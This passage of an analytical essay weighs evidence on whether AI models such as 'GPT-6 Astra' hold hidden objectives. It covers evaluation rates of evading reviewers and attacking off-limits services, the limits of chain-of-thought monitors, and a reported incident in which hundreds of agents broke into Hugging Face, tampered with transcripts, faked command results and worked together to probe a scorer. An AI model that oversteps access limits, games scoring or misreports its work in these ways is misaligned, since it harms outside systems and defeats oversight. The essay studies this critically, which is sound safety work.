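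The comparison with Sol has a good deal of support. OpenAI ran both models through situations that tempt a model to overstep:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service while stuck on a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
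| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the tests in the top two rows after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra to pass them. For the simulated tasks, it took real requests from its own staff, had each model write the next turn, and used a monitor to grade the result.

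The monitor used the models' chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and these are less informative for Astra than for Sol. If, hypothetically, it caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. The real difference in detection rates is probably smaller, because actions such as deleting someone's data are visible without reasoning text.

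The monitor also had a higher grade for misbehaviour that formed part of a broader misaligned plan, which is the nearest thing in these results to a search for a hidden objective. Neither model received that grade. If the monitor catches a proportion *s* of such cases, a clean record over *n* tasks gives

r < 3 / (s × n)

with 95% confidence. A perfect monitor would put the rate below about one in 18,000 tasks, while one that caught a tenth of cases would put it below about one in 1,800. Both figures apply only to tasks like these.

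Results from outside testers were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it misbehaved in 2 of 500. This large drop suggests that Astra was reading its instructions too permissively, because an aim it held regardless of instructions should have persisted. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

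Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI bases its claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol on tests, simulated use and reading the chain of thought. It says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. Its conclusion is therefore about how Astra behaves compared with Sol, and read that way, the evidence supports it fairly well. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Citing the card as proof that Astra has no aims of its own goes beyond what OpenAI claims.

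### "They don't actually want anything"

Some commentators think it is a mistake to look for a model's aims at all. The Kansas City researchers argue that because language models aren't sentient, they don't want anything, and Newport stresses that a trained model is static.

One can build a stronger argument from these remarks. A trained model is a fixed list of numbers used to turn text into more text. When it works as an agent, a person sets the task, and ordinary software feeds the model's output back to it. If the task and the habits it learned in training explain everything it does, then saying it also has an aim of its own adds nothing to the explanation.

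The developers' findings lend this some support. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as permitted. Anthropic's account of the Mythos episodes is similar. In both accounts, the model was pursuing a goal the user had set and chose only the means itself.

A chess engine is as static as a trained network and feels nothing, but it still chooses moves that help it win. An agent can also keep information outside its weights, for example in notes that another agent reads later.

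The tool view works well as a default explanation for a particular incident. It is much weaker as a general claim that models have no aims of their own. The usual evidence for that claim is that models are static and predict words, but this would also be true of a model that had learned in training to put passing tests ahead of serving users.

### "You Don't Get What You Train For"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from similar facts about training but reach a position almost opposite to the tool view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody chooses what a network ends up wanting, because engineers grow networks instead of crafting them, and training keeps whatever internal drives happened to produce good results. The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" compares this with human tastes. A liking for sweet food helped our ancestors get enough energy,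 and we now satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost none. They also expect more capable systems to pursue their goals more persistently, because they think training on hard problems rewards persistence.

The argument's starting point is sound, since the agent that ran past the coin shows that training can produce aims nobody chose. But a network trained this way might still have acceptable aims, or nothing that should be called an aim. Concluding that its aims will be alien in nearly every case requires knowing what training favours, and an analogy with evolution is weak evidence about gradient descent.

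Their forecast is about machines far more capable than people, so the behavior of today's models, good or bad, neither refutes nor establishes it. That is not a flaw in a forecast, but it means the argument cannot show whether Claude or Astra has a hidden objective now. It fails the same test as the tool view, because a network with no unwanted aims would have been grown in the same way.

Incidents could help settle the matter if the two sides expected different ones. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the incident, wrote that people had predicted it long ago. It should have surprised anyone who expected a tool to stop when its task proved impossible. But anyone who expected agents to be over-eager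 to finish a task would also have expected an incident of this kind, so the agents' reasons matter.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark.

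METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took a different view. It wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the agents' work.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. This was too much to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents went through the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason they found for joining.

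| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tag counts for the two leading explanations are close, at 97 and 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts to about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

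The agents' situation provides a better argument. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they had no need to steal any. Many were also confident that their own problem was impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. However, the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained another way, so in their view a stolen flag was nearly useless, while knowing how the scorer worked might be very useful. OpenAI had not actually set up such a check.

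METR's account of the motive is therefore plausible, but its evidence has limits. A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the agent. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not query it to see whether changing one condition changed the behaviour. Most of the transcripts lacked some activity, and about 7% contained commands whose results an agent had faked. The faked results METR found were only small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

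METR used the model Sol to analyze the text, but about 5% of the agents in the attack were also running Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it. One LessWrong commenter objected that this method would fail catastrophically if models were scheming together. The objection seems right, though METR had few alternatives with so much text and only six days.

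### Why this is not yet a standing hidden objective

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But breaking an instruction does not prove that an agent has an aim of its own. It may be pursuing the assigned task by forbidden means, especially when the permitted means can't work. These agents also received requests from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. One researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

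There is a reasonable case for attributing some objective to these systems. They tried to replace the target program, alter their own transcripts and interfere with the marking. These are different ways of getting a passing score, and the instructions did not tell the systems to get one by whatever means worked.

But the agents wrote openly about this aim in their reasoning, so it was not well hidden. The aim also doesn't explain everything they did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which makes little sense if each wanted only a high score for itself.

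It is harder to say whether the objective was a standing one. It might have come from the combination of impossible problems, a scorer and hundreds of other agents, and been absent from ordinary work. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model problems it can solve, tasks that nobody scores, and work with no other agents in reach. In OpenAI's later test, Sol attacked an off-limits service in 55.4% of runs, which shows that its tendency returns under similar conditions but reveals little about other conditions.

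METR did not investigate whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Its agreement with OpenAI put these questions out of scope.

### How to word a claim

METR's report usefully lists what its authors did not examine, so a reader can see that the motive attributed to the model applies to one incident and not to its character. A company that claims its model has no hidden objective should also list what it did not examine. It should first say whether by "objective" it means an internal goal, behaviour that the instructions don't explain, or a stable preference.

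A report on a deployed system should describe its searches for hidden objectives in enough detail for readers to judge what those searches could have found. "We tested the model extensively" is too vague, because readers need to know how many conversations there were, whether they came from real use, whether the model had trained on the same tests, and whether anyone examined its activations.

Companies should also report how often the same people, using the same methods, find objectives that others have planted. A trial as small as the one with three saboteurs establishes little. To show with 95% confidence that they find more than 90% of planted objectives, auditors would have to find 29 out of 29, and to show that they find more than 99%, they would have to find 299 out of 299.

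For the coding assistant that might delete failing tests, a well-worded claim could read as follows (the numbers are made up):

> We looked for any tendency to make tests pass in ways that harm the user, whatever the cause. We reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen tasks from last month and ran 400 new ones in which the assistant could edit the tests but not fix the bug. A separate team spent two weeks examining the assistant's activations. We found no such tendency. Using the same methods, these reviewers had previously found 24 of 30 objectives that colleagues planted in copies of the assistant. None of the 30 depended on a rare trigger, and we did not study the assistant when it works alongside other agents.

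This statement is longer than "our assistant has no hidden goals", but a customer can act on it. Finding 24 of 30 planted objectives is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 61% to 92%, and that range applies only to planted objectives. A customer who plans to run fifty copies of the assistant together also learns that nobody has tested them that way.

Someone who alleges that a model has a hidden objective should name the objective, say which other explanations follow-up experiments ruled out, and report how often the same method flags models that have no hidden objective. They should also list the settings in which nobody has looked for the behaviour. For the agents at Hugging Face, those include almost every setting except ExploitGym.
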